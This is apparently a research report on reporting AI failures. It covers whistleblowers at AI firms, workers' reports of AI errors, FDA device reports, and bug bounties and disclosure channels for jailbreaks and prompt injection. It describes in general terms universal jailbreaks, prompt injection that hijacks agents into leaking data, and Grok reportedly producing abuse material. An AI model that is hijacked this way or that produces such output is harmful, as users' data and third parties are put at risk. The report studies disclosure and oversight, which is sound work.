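| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety precautions and the Autopilot driving feature | Yes | His reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles |
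| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that produced violent and sexualised pictures | Yes | Microsoft updated some safety features |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Algorithms that amplified harmful content | No | Her testimony influenced EU and UK laws on online safety |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Suppression of knowledge about AI risks | No | His case influenced whistleblower legislation, including SB 53 |

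Four of the six went to their employer before going outside the company. AIWI's announcement of the collection gives the impression that all six did, which does not match its own case list. Even four of six is evidence against the idea that whistleblowers typically go straight to the press, at least in this group.

AIWI also found that every case had some effect on the company. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because AIWI counts greater scrutiny from the public or regulators as an effect, and a whistleblower who attracted no scrutiny would hardly be well known enough to appear in the collection. It is also difficult to tell how much each whistleblower caused. Poulson's resignation was part of a wider protest by Google's staff, and AIWI concedes that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and later legislation is unknown. The Tesla and Facebook cases concern cars and social media,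 not the development of advanced AI models.

The personal consequences varied widely. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put at risk about $2 million in shares, 85% of his family's wealth. In June 2024 he and other current and former AI staff called for a "Right to Warn" the public about AI risks. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a briefing that argues for legal protection, counts thirteen people behind that call. Krupski, who had helped prevent an accident at Tesla before he reported his concerns, said the company then put him under surveillance and sanctioned him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 but has not found work. Jones still works for Microsoft. Three of the six have founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account.

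### Anonymous sources

Between March 2025 and February 2026, AIWI followed 30 cases of anonymous sources speaking to journalists, and judged that 16 related to AI safety. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists stories based on anything from a single source to hundreds of interviews for a book. Seven of the listed cases concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic.

The clearest result followed an August 2025 Reuters report on a 200-page Meta policy document that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. AIWI identifies the source as an anonymous Meta employee. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. It is reasonable to credit the disclosure with at least Meta's revision, because anyone could compare the policy before and after publication.

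At xAI, more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for the Grok chatbot described users' requests for child sexual abuse material, and some said that Grok produced it. One worker quit because there was so much of it. xAI sent no reports in 2024 to the US clearing house for such material, while other companies sent 67,000 reports related to AI. Former employees later told the Washington Post that safety staff had repeatedly warned management that the company's tools could make abuse images possible. The safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. As at OpenAI, staff spoke up internally first, and the details became public only after people talked to a newspaper.

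Eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing, including one who had helped test the o3 model, told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had cut testing time from months to days. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, supported their account. AIWI says the story reshaped the debate about OpenAI's safety rules and prompted questions from Congress, but does not report a return to longer tests.

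In at least three of these sixteen cases, the main sources were not AI company staff. A former Pentagon official described xAI's defence contract, people familiar with a government cost-cutting team described its use of Grok to monitor federal workers, and leaders of non-profits described subpoenas they had received from OpenAI. Some of the concerns are also only loosely related to AI safety, such as slow progress on Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres.

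AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure has become far more common than named disclosure, because it found sixteen anonymous cases in one year and only six named ones in nearly a decade. The comparison is weak because AIWI selected both groups from larger pools and used different periods. Journalists also often describe several employees as "people familiar with the matter", which makes anonymous cases easy to find. The conclusion may be right, but supporting it would require counting all known cases of both kinds over the same years.

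An employer may still identify an employee who speaks anonymously to a newspaper. In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly gave it news articles, and it searched for staff who could have seen the leaked information. The story relies on one anonymous source. If it is accurate, an employee who quotes a memo that only a few people received takes a considerable risk of being identified, even if the journalist never names them.

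### Leaving instead of reporting

Employees who don't trust the internal channels can also resign. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

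Neither objection is well suited to a hotline. A compliance officer can investigate whether somebody skipped a required test, but cannot do much about the view that a company should not be building such powerful systems so quickly. Resigning in public may be a more effective way to protest a company's overall direction, and it attracts attention that an internal report would not.

Resignation is a much worse way to get a particular flaw fixed. It gives the company no case to investigate and no deadline for an answer. The person who understood the problem loses access to the evidence and will not be there to notice the next one. Leaving can also restrict what people say. AIWI, relying on a post on the online forum LessWrong, says more than 500 former OpenAI employees had signed lifelong promises not to criticise the company. They had risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused.

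Some employees speak up before they resign. Poulson spent about a month asking for explanations inside Google before he left, and some Meta engineers raised concerns about the Llama 4 models before leaving. At OpenAI, at least two researchers quit after the company became more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote on leaving that the team was torn between rigorous research and acting as the company's advocate. A resignation alone does not show whether the person first told a manager, used a hotline or said nothing, and a brief public statement may not either.

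AIWI's survey with Coventry University is for employees of six AI companies, so it will miss people who have resigned. If employees who raised concerns and got no answer are the most likely to leave, a survey of the remaining staff will make a company look more responsive than it was. Interviews with people who recently left would help correct this, if someone other than their former employer conducts them.

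## Do people who use AI at work report the errors they see?

Most people who see AI fail at work are using a tool that their employer bought or that they found themselves and use without having asked permission. In a 2026 survey, more than a quarter of employees who used AI had seen it produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output, but there is little direct evidence of how many reported it. Health care is the best place to look for such evidence, because American hospitals have had to report serious harm from medical devices since 1991. Even there, most AI devices have no reports against them, and hospitals usually have no duty to report an error that a clinician catches in time.

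### A survey of fear

The survey comes from WRITER (2026), which sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Between December 2025 and January 2026 they questioned 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees in the US and several other countries, mostly European, at organisations with at least 100 staff. All the employees already used generative AI at work. WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes them as non-technical, and WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) shows that half were managers.

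HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of the employees surveyed had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output at work. Three in ten felt unsafe telling their employer about AI that behaved harmfully or unethically, because they feared retaliation.

If everyone answered both questions, about 336 people had seen such output and about 360 felt unsafe. The two groups could overlap almost entirely or not at all, and people who feel unsafe don't always stay silent. The two percentages are compatible with any reporting rate from zero to 100%, so they don't establish the headline's claim that employees "stay silent."

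The fear may have little to do with AI, since it is about as common as the fear of reporting misconduct in general that Outten & Golden's poll found among Americans. But AI could give employees another reason to be afraid. Of the executives WRITER surveyed, 60% planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and someone who complains about a tool may worry about being mistaken for one of them.

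HRreview contrasts the employees' fear with the confidence of executives, 90% of whom believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The two results conflict less than they seem to. If most of the other seven in ten employees feel safe, executives could be right that staff are generally comfortable but wrong about a large minority.

WRITER also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells companies tools for supervising AI. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents the survey as a publicity success and quotes a WRITER executive praising the firm for "driving lead velocity", or bringing in potential customers faster. This is a reason for someone with nothing to sell to ask the same questions, though it doesn't make the answers false. A better survey would also separate the three kinds of bad output, because a biased job advert and a dangerous instruction call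 for different reports.

### Whether workers know whom to tell

Fear can deter people from reporting only if they know of somewhere to report. The closest evidence on whether they do concerns awareness of AI policies in general. In March 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 355 American clinicians for Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells information and software to hospitals (the sample is described in Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*). TechTarget reports that only 21% of physicians and 36% of nurses knew of a published policy on using generative AI at their organisation.

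Among those who knew of a policy, 35% were aware of guidelines for checking whether output was accurate. If that share was the same in both professions, about 7% of physicians and 13% of nurses knew of such guidelines. These figures are a poor substitute for an awareness rate, because some employers may have had no policy, and a nurse who has never seen an AI policy may still know where to find the hospital's ordinary incident form.

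Workers who see an error may sometimes have nobody to report it to. Asana, which sells work management software, surveyed 2,025 workers, about half of them in the UK. Startups Magazine's *UK companies lack accountability on AI errors* reports that Asana concluded the average organisation has not made anyone accountable for AI agents' mistakes. An employee of such an organisation could report an agent's error to the IT department, a manager or the supplier, but each might reasonably think it was someone else's job to deal with it.

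An employer could find out more by asking employees, "If an AI tool gave you a dangerous answer today, who would you tell?" It would then have to check their answers against the reporting route it had set up, because employees may be confident but wrong.

### Tools the employer has banned

Some workers know the right channel but have a good reason to avoid it. In WRITER's survey, 16% of employees said they were using AI systems that their employer had explicitly banned. In a survey of more than 1,000 employed Americans for the CV-writing service Resume Now, 15% had used AI without telling their manager, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026).

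Use of outside tools is much more common than that. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 70% use free public tools, while 42% use tools their employer provides. But many employers allow public tools, so the 70% figure doesn't measure rule-breaking.

Suppose an accounts clerk pastes a client's figures into a banned chatbot and notices that the tax calculation it returns is badly wrong. A useful report would name the tool, give the input and describe the error. But naming the tool would reveal that the clerk broke the ban, and giving the input would reveal that confidential data left the company. Reporting anonymously would not help much if only one person handles that client. The clerk could instead redo the calculation without anyone finding out. A colleague who found the same error in an approved tool could report it without admitting to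 breaking a rule.

The worker's employer may also take a harsh view. WRITER counts both using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI as forms of "sabotage". *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) also lists tampering with performance reviews as sabotage. But the motive many workers gave for using banned tools does not sound like sabotage, since 40% of those who used them told WRITER that they were doing whatever it took to finish their work.

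No one knows how many reports employers lose in this way, and the deterrent itself is inferred from people's incentives. If the 16% saw as many errors as their colleagues but reported none, an employer would lose about 16% of its potential reports. That share is modest, but the lost reports would concern tools that the employer had not checked and might not know were in use.

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by protecting people who admit mistakes. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares American systems for reporting harmful events. One of them, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the aviation regulator, protects people who report from civil liability and from enforcement action such as suspension of a pilot's certificate. An employer could likewise promise not to discipline anyone for what an AI error report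 reveals. The promise would probably have to exclude deliberate harm, and some staff might take it as permission to ignore the ban.

### How a clinician's observation reaches the regulator

Hospitals already have a channel for reporting problems with some AI tools. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices, including software that meets the legal definition of a device. That definition excludes general-purpose chatbots, even when a doctor consults one about a patient. According to FDA records, hospitals and similar facilities have had a duty to report since November 1991.

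1. A clinician notices that an output is wrong, realises that a device produced it and tells the hospital through its internal procedure. The clinician can also write directly to the FDA through MedWatch, its voluntary reporting programme.
2. The hospital considers the consequences. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* give it 10 working days to report a death connected with a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, and to the FDA only if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. It may report a malfunction, but does not have to.
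3. The manufacturer decides whether it must report to the FDA. It has to report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, gives the usual deadline as 30 calendar days, or five working days if the problem needs urgent action to protect public health.
4. The FDA publishes the report. For decades device reports have gone into a database called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for all the products it regulates, and AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* gave May as the planned date for replacing MAUDE.

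Suppose an AI tool misses a bleed on a brain scan, but the radiologist spots it. Nobody is hurt, so the hospital has no duty to report the error. If the hospital tells the manufacturer anyway, the manufacturer may well have to tell the FDA, because the same failure could kill the next patient. The manufacturer's legal duty to report therefore depends on the hospital choosing to tell it, unless it discovers the failure some other way.

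### What the FDA has received

Three groups of researchers have counted the reports on AI medical devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) gives 489 reports, which concerned 36 of the 691 devices examined. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) has the highest count, more than 1,460 between 2015 and 2024. The totals differ partly because the researchers used different device lists and periods.

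Malfunctions make up 91% of the reports in the first set, 94% in the second and about 92% in the third, and nearly all the rest are injuries. Malfunctions are the only category that hospitals don't have to report, so the database depends heavily on manufacturers, who can report only the problems they hear about or find themselves.

Two types of product account for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied: a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor that patients use at home (275). A good part of the evidence therefore comes from patients rather than clinicians. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are unusually bad, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

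Most AI medical devices have no reports in MAUDE. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports for only 52 of 903 devices, or about 6%. A device with no reports may be very safe, it may hardly be used, or its users may never report problems. MAUDE does not record how often devices are used, which makes these explanations harder to tell apart. The number of devices is growing quickly. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 with FDA clearance or approval by December 2025.

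Counting the reports that concern the AI itself is harder still, because an AI device can also fail through a broken part, a bad image or a user's mistake. MAUDE's three main categories (malfunction, injury and death) don't separate these causes. As a rough guide, Ren and colleagues combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries and found 77 devices with a problem in at least one source. About half (38) had software problems, a category that covers ordinary bugs as well as AI errors. Nearly a quarter (18) had at least one record coded as having insufficient information. These are shares of devices, not reports, so a monitor with hundreds of reports counts the same as a scanner with one.

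Babic and colleagues found that none of their 943 reports gave the location of the event and 32% gave no date. They also state that 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, although their counts come to 65%. Both figures are well above the 43% for medical devices in general. Missing fields make it hard to learn whether a tool fails more often in certain hospitals or with certain users, although a report's written description may contain the missing information.

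The descriptions sometimes contradict the category. Both deaths in the set involved users of the glucose monitor, and the reporter didn't blame the device in either case. One "injury" followed a heart scan analysis that wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Conversely, a system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could easily be fatal.

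### The errors that professionals correct

Even a complete and accurate MAUDE would miss most of the mistakes that clinicians correct. Someone who reviews an AI tool's output expects to find errors in it. In a survey of 1,000 American workers who use AI, 70% defined reliable AI as AI with some human review, according to HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*. Such a worker treats a wrong draft as something to edit, and the corrected document shows no sign of the error.

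Reporting every correction would take far too much time. If it takes ten seconds to fix a drug name and ten minutes to fill in an incident form, a doctor who fixes six a day would spend a minute on corrections and an hour on forms. It makes sense not to report any single slip. But when hundreds of doctors leave the same slip unreported, the supplier never learns that its software keeps confusing two drugs, and eventually a tired doctor signs off on the wrong one.

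The small number of near misses on record suggests that many go unreported. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. If clinicians catch more errors than they let through, near misses should outnumber harms.

Some AI errors aren't apparent to the person using the tool. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. A doctor who sees one healthy patient with an 80% score has no reason to report an error, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. The error becomes apparent only when someone compares all 100 scores with the outcomes. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers submit regular performance updates, which could catch this kind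 of error without relying on clinicians to notice it.

They also describe a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors stop looking at it. The doctors have no malfunction to report, so the manufacturer may assume they are satisfied. In other cases, staff don't know that AI is involved. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* identifies this problem among both patients and frontline workers. Underreporting of medical device problems predates AI. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to connect an event with a device and not knowing how to report among the causes. Drug side effects are similarly underreported.

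Some of the people who manage safety are also unsure whether they have seen AI errors. ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Only 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and ECRI was promoting a reporting service, but the figures suggest that many errors don't reach patients. The FDA's rules seldom require hospitals to report such errors.

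To collect these cases, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 to cover suspected AI errors, including those that someone caught beforehand. The network, which dates from 1972, is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. The FDA may also change its approach. That same month, it asked for views on how to monitor medical devices that use generative AI once they are on the market (FDA, 2026).

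A clinician still has to stop work to use either channel. Software could collect some of this information automatically by comparing each AI draft with the version the clinician signs and counting the changes. A hospital could then see that doctors had replaced the same drug name 40 times in a month, even if none had filed a report. Someone would have to separate corrections from changes of style, and the count would include only the errors that clinicians noticed. That is a serious limit if they check as little as the workers in Resume Now's survey, 35% of whom rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it.

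## Can outside researchers report flaws, and how many take part in bug bounties?

Outside researchers can report an ordinary security flaw to most AI vendors, but they have far fewer places to report a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give output its safeguards are meant to block. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes, while OpenAI and Anthropic accept most jailbreak reports only from people they have vetted who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The two bounties with the fullest published figures drew a few hundred participants each. These participants had accepted an invitation to look for flaws, so the figures don't measure what share of people who notice a flaw report it.

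### What AI vendors accept

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a published statement of what outsiders may test, what they may report and how the company will respond. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors use such policies. They took the vendors from Gartner, a market research firm that lists AI products in nine categories, and counted each company once. Using Gartner's lists meant they didn't have to trust companies' own claims to be in the AI business. But the lists favour established products, so they are unlikely to include a small start-up that has put a new website around someone else's chatbot.

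To find out how someone could report a flaw to each company, Piao and colleagues then searched three bug bounty platforms, the web, the company's own site and "security.txt" files, which many websites use to publish a security contact. They found a way to report flaws at 168 of the 264 companies (64%). About 40% of the 264 run a bug bounty, 16% accept reports without paying for them, and another 21 companies (8%) give little more than a contact address. The researchers may have missed channels at some of the other 96 companies, but someone who happened to find a flaw would probably search less thoroughly.

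Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They also sorted all 264 vendors into three types:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) tell researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively support such reports. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
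- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) accept security reports but have not updated their policies to mention AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) either have no channel at all (96) or refuse reports about AI (7).

These counts are slightly inconsistent. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports must all mention AI, which makes 53 rather than 48. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall conclusion.

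Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still act on a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, one such vendor, makes an AI coding tool and has fixed a prompt injection flaw, in which text planted by an attacker hijacks a model. Another 49 of these vendors use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which let researchers choose an AI category when they file a report. Researchers who file this way can't know beforehand whether the vendor will consider the report.

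Even vendors whose policies mention AI may reject reports of many AI problems. The table shows how often these policies put each problem in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its workings) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
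| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Almost any bug bounty program would accept a report of a flaw that let an AI scribe reveal another patient's notes. If a scribe dropped the word "null" from a diagnosis, the error would probably count as harmful output or hallucination, and the scribe's maker would be more likely to exclude the report than to accept it.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems. The 41% is probably inflated because the database relies on news, but the gap is still wide.

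The vendors' most common reasons for excluding a problem were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or was expected behaviour (seven). OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. That is a fair reason not to pay for each one, since a bounty works best when the company can fix a flaw and check that it stays fixed, but it is a weaker reason for having no channel to report them.

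Policies have changed since the researchers finished collecting them in August 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm but aren't conventional security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, attacks that trick an AI agent into leaking a user's data, if they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, although OpenAI runs separate private bounties for some of them.

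*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a flaw can do substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario. The threshold for how often an attack must work helps OpenAI's staff confirm that a flaw is real, but it would exclude an attack that works one time in five. Someone who tried that attack on 1,000 users would succeed with about 200 of them.

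### Finding the right form

Besides finding that many AI researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, Longpre and colleagues found that still fewer knew of the bodies that coordinate reports across companies, such as CERT. Software security specialists are more familiar with those bodies. In their comparison of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues identified five problems with the way the systems are designed:

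1. Channels are hard to find, and researchers can't easily tell what will happen to a report. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and nine allow public disclosure.
2. It is often unclear what a system accepts, and each sorts flaws into different categories.
3. The forms ask for different information. OpenAI's security form has four compulsory fields, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA's has at least 18. Developers want to know which version of a model failed and through which product, but most forms ask only for the model's name.
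4. Recipients seldom share reports with everyone affected. Eight of the systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models could have the same flaw.
5. Only the AI Incident Database's form gives reporters any guidance on child sexual abuse material.

The lack of sharing matters because a flaw in one model often affects others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call for a shared system and write that many researchers report no flaws or tell only one developer. They do not say how many, so this is informed opinion and not a reporting rate.

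FLARE-AI, the single form that Longpre and colleagues propose, is meant to do the copying for the researcher. It works as follows.

1. The researcher describes the flaw and names the affected system. Six fields are compulsory, and people with more to tell can fill in up to 30.
2. If the report names a particular model, the software suggests sending it to the model's developer as well as relevant coordinators and incident databases.
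3. The researcher chooses who should receive the report, or just downloads it and sends it personally. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.
4. The software sends the same report to each chosen recipient, through a direct connection or an official email address. It uses a standard format that the recipients' own software can read.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are an exception. The form directs those reporters to the authorities and does not accept the material.

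When Zhu and colleagues launched FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, although their paper describes automatic delivery to a choice of dozens. For the rest, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download, and researchers had to send the report themselves. A month later, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote that the tool could route reports to CERT but called the project early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to engage.

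Even the demonstration could raise awareness, because its site lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each. Someone will have to update the list as programmes change. Anthropic, for instance, has closed an older disclosure programme on HackerOne and now directs reports to its bug bounty.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes in its wording and options. This is useful evidence that people can complete the form. Longpre and colleagues leave the question of whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes to future work. A shared form also can't make a company accept a type of flaw it has excluded, so a jailbreak report might reach several developers at once and be out of scope at most of them.

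### Where a jailbreak can go

Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they know the process well but are also parties to the dispute.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper told xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The company excludes problems with its models from its bug bounty and refers researchers to an email address. Barton-Cooper emailed that address with screenshots of extremely dangerous answers and received only an automated reply.

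One unanswered email doesn't show how xAI treats reports in general, and the company may have fixed the flaw without saying so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from acknowledging reports. Still, the sender could not tell whether anyone had read the message. Piao and colleagues required only a contact address to count a company among the 64% with a channel.

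Gleave's contacts at the companies help FAR.AI get its findings heard. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers, though they listen, dispute how serious the findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Researchers without such contacts may also worry about breaking a developer's rules, which often forbid attempts to obtain harmful output. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of policies mentioning AI promised researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of other policies. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, however, its promise may not cover people who report them.

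The main routes for reporting jailbreaks in mid-2026 were as follows.

| Company and type of jailbreak | Who can report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: cyberattacks, Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No confidentiality agreement; no payment |
| Anthropic: biological and similar weapons | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement; up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI: biological risks | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
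| Google | Any user, through feedback tools in the product | Outside the bounty; no acknowledgement |
| xAI | Anyone, by email | Outside the bounty |
| Meta | – | Outside the bounty |

Google has explained its position more fully than most. It argued in the policy that Piao and colleagues examined that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. It prefers reports made inside the product because, it says, fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

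The point about the user's own session is reasonable when someone coaxes a chatbot into being rude, but much less convincing when the answer could help that user hurt other people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes must take so long, since some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a fix, because a company can often block a known jailbreak quickly without making its model resistant to new ones.

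Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found them unsuitable for a serious report. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot explain the method used to get it, and Google neither confirms receipt nor promises to act. A separate form for illegal content has similar limits. Google could still use these tools to learn which kinds of bad answers users run into most.

### Confidentiality

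OpenAI and Anthropic offer money for dangerous jailbreaks, but participants must keep their findings confidential. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing programme for its newest models, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and kept the agreement. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, prohibit participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without consent, even after the company has resolved them.

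There is a good case for some secrecy, because anyone can use a jailbreak that is published before the company has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements reduce this danger. Secrecy may need to last longer than it does for flaws in ordinary software, because a jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's. The harmful answers a jailbreak produces can also remain dangerous for years.

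None of this requires a permanent ban on discussing the finding. Software researchers have traditionally agreed to an embargo of a few months, during which they could still warn other affected companies privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but allow a general description after a fix or a set period. They also want researchers to be free to notify governments and other developers, which current agreements don't clearly permit. Companies may already share some findings without the researchers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to an industry group whose members have agreed to exchange such information, though how much they exchange is not public.

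The agreements also make it harder to question a company's decision about a report. If OpenAI or Anthropic decides that a jailbreak is minor, the person who found it cannot publish the evidence for others to judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies have an incentive to play down such findings, and that participants cannot see the criteria in advance.

Anthropic has tried more open terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks. It suspended access to Claude Fable 5 when the US government intervened over a reported jailbreak. After restoring access, it invited security researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may do so without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. They attribute this openness to government pressure, which is plausible given the order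 of events but hard to prove.

Anthropic also published a draft scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Staff may raise the resulting level but not lower it. A researcher could at least use the scale to dispute a particular score, although Anthropic still does the scoring.

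It is unclear how many people the confidentiality terms put off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, who found the biology bounty interesting but thought signing was "a lot to ask". A few such comments don't show how common the objection is. OpenAI's announcement does not include the number of people who applied, were accepted or submitted anything.

### How many people take part

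The fullest account of participation comes from a bounty that Anthropic ran to test a new set of safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report the number of people at almost every stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | 800 |
| People invited | 405 |
| Active participants | 183 |
| Reports submitted | 113 |

Anthropic invited people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Of those invited, 45% became active, which Sharma and colleagues defined as making at least 15 requests and having the safeguards block at least three. One person could submit several reports, so at most 113 people (62% of active participants and 28% of those invited) reported anything.

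Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the work, or about 42 hours per report, though the figure per report could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 66. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public for a week. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and $55,000 in prizes for four winning entries. But a chart in the post gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first of eight levels. If the chart is right, the participant total leaves out everyone who tried the challenge but didn't pass the first level.

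Most other programmes publish less, and each counts something different.

| Programme | What the organiser or press counted | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bounty for Claude Fable 5, 2026 | About 100,000 attempts | – |
| Anthropic's private bounty for Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 2,000 submissions | – |
| OpenAI's security bounty, April 2023 to March 2026 | 409 rewarded flaws | Up to $100,000 each |
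| OpenAI's safety bounty, opened March 2026 | 6 rewarded flaws in an early count | $250 on average in the latest three months |
| Google's AI hacking event in Tokyo, 2025 | 70 valid reports | $400,000 |

The two figures for Fable 5 come from SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Such totals are risky to compare because an "attempt" may be a single message to the model, and a determined participant could make hundreds in an afternoon. Neither figure measures how many people took part.

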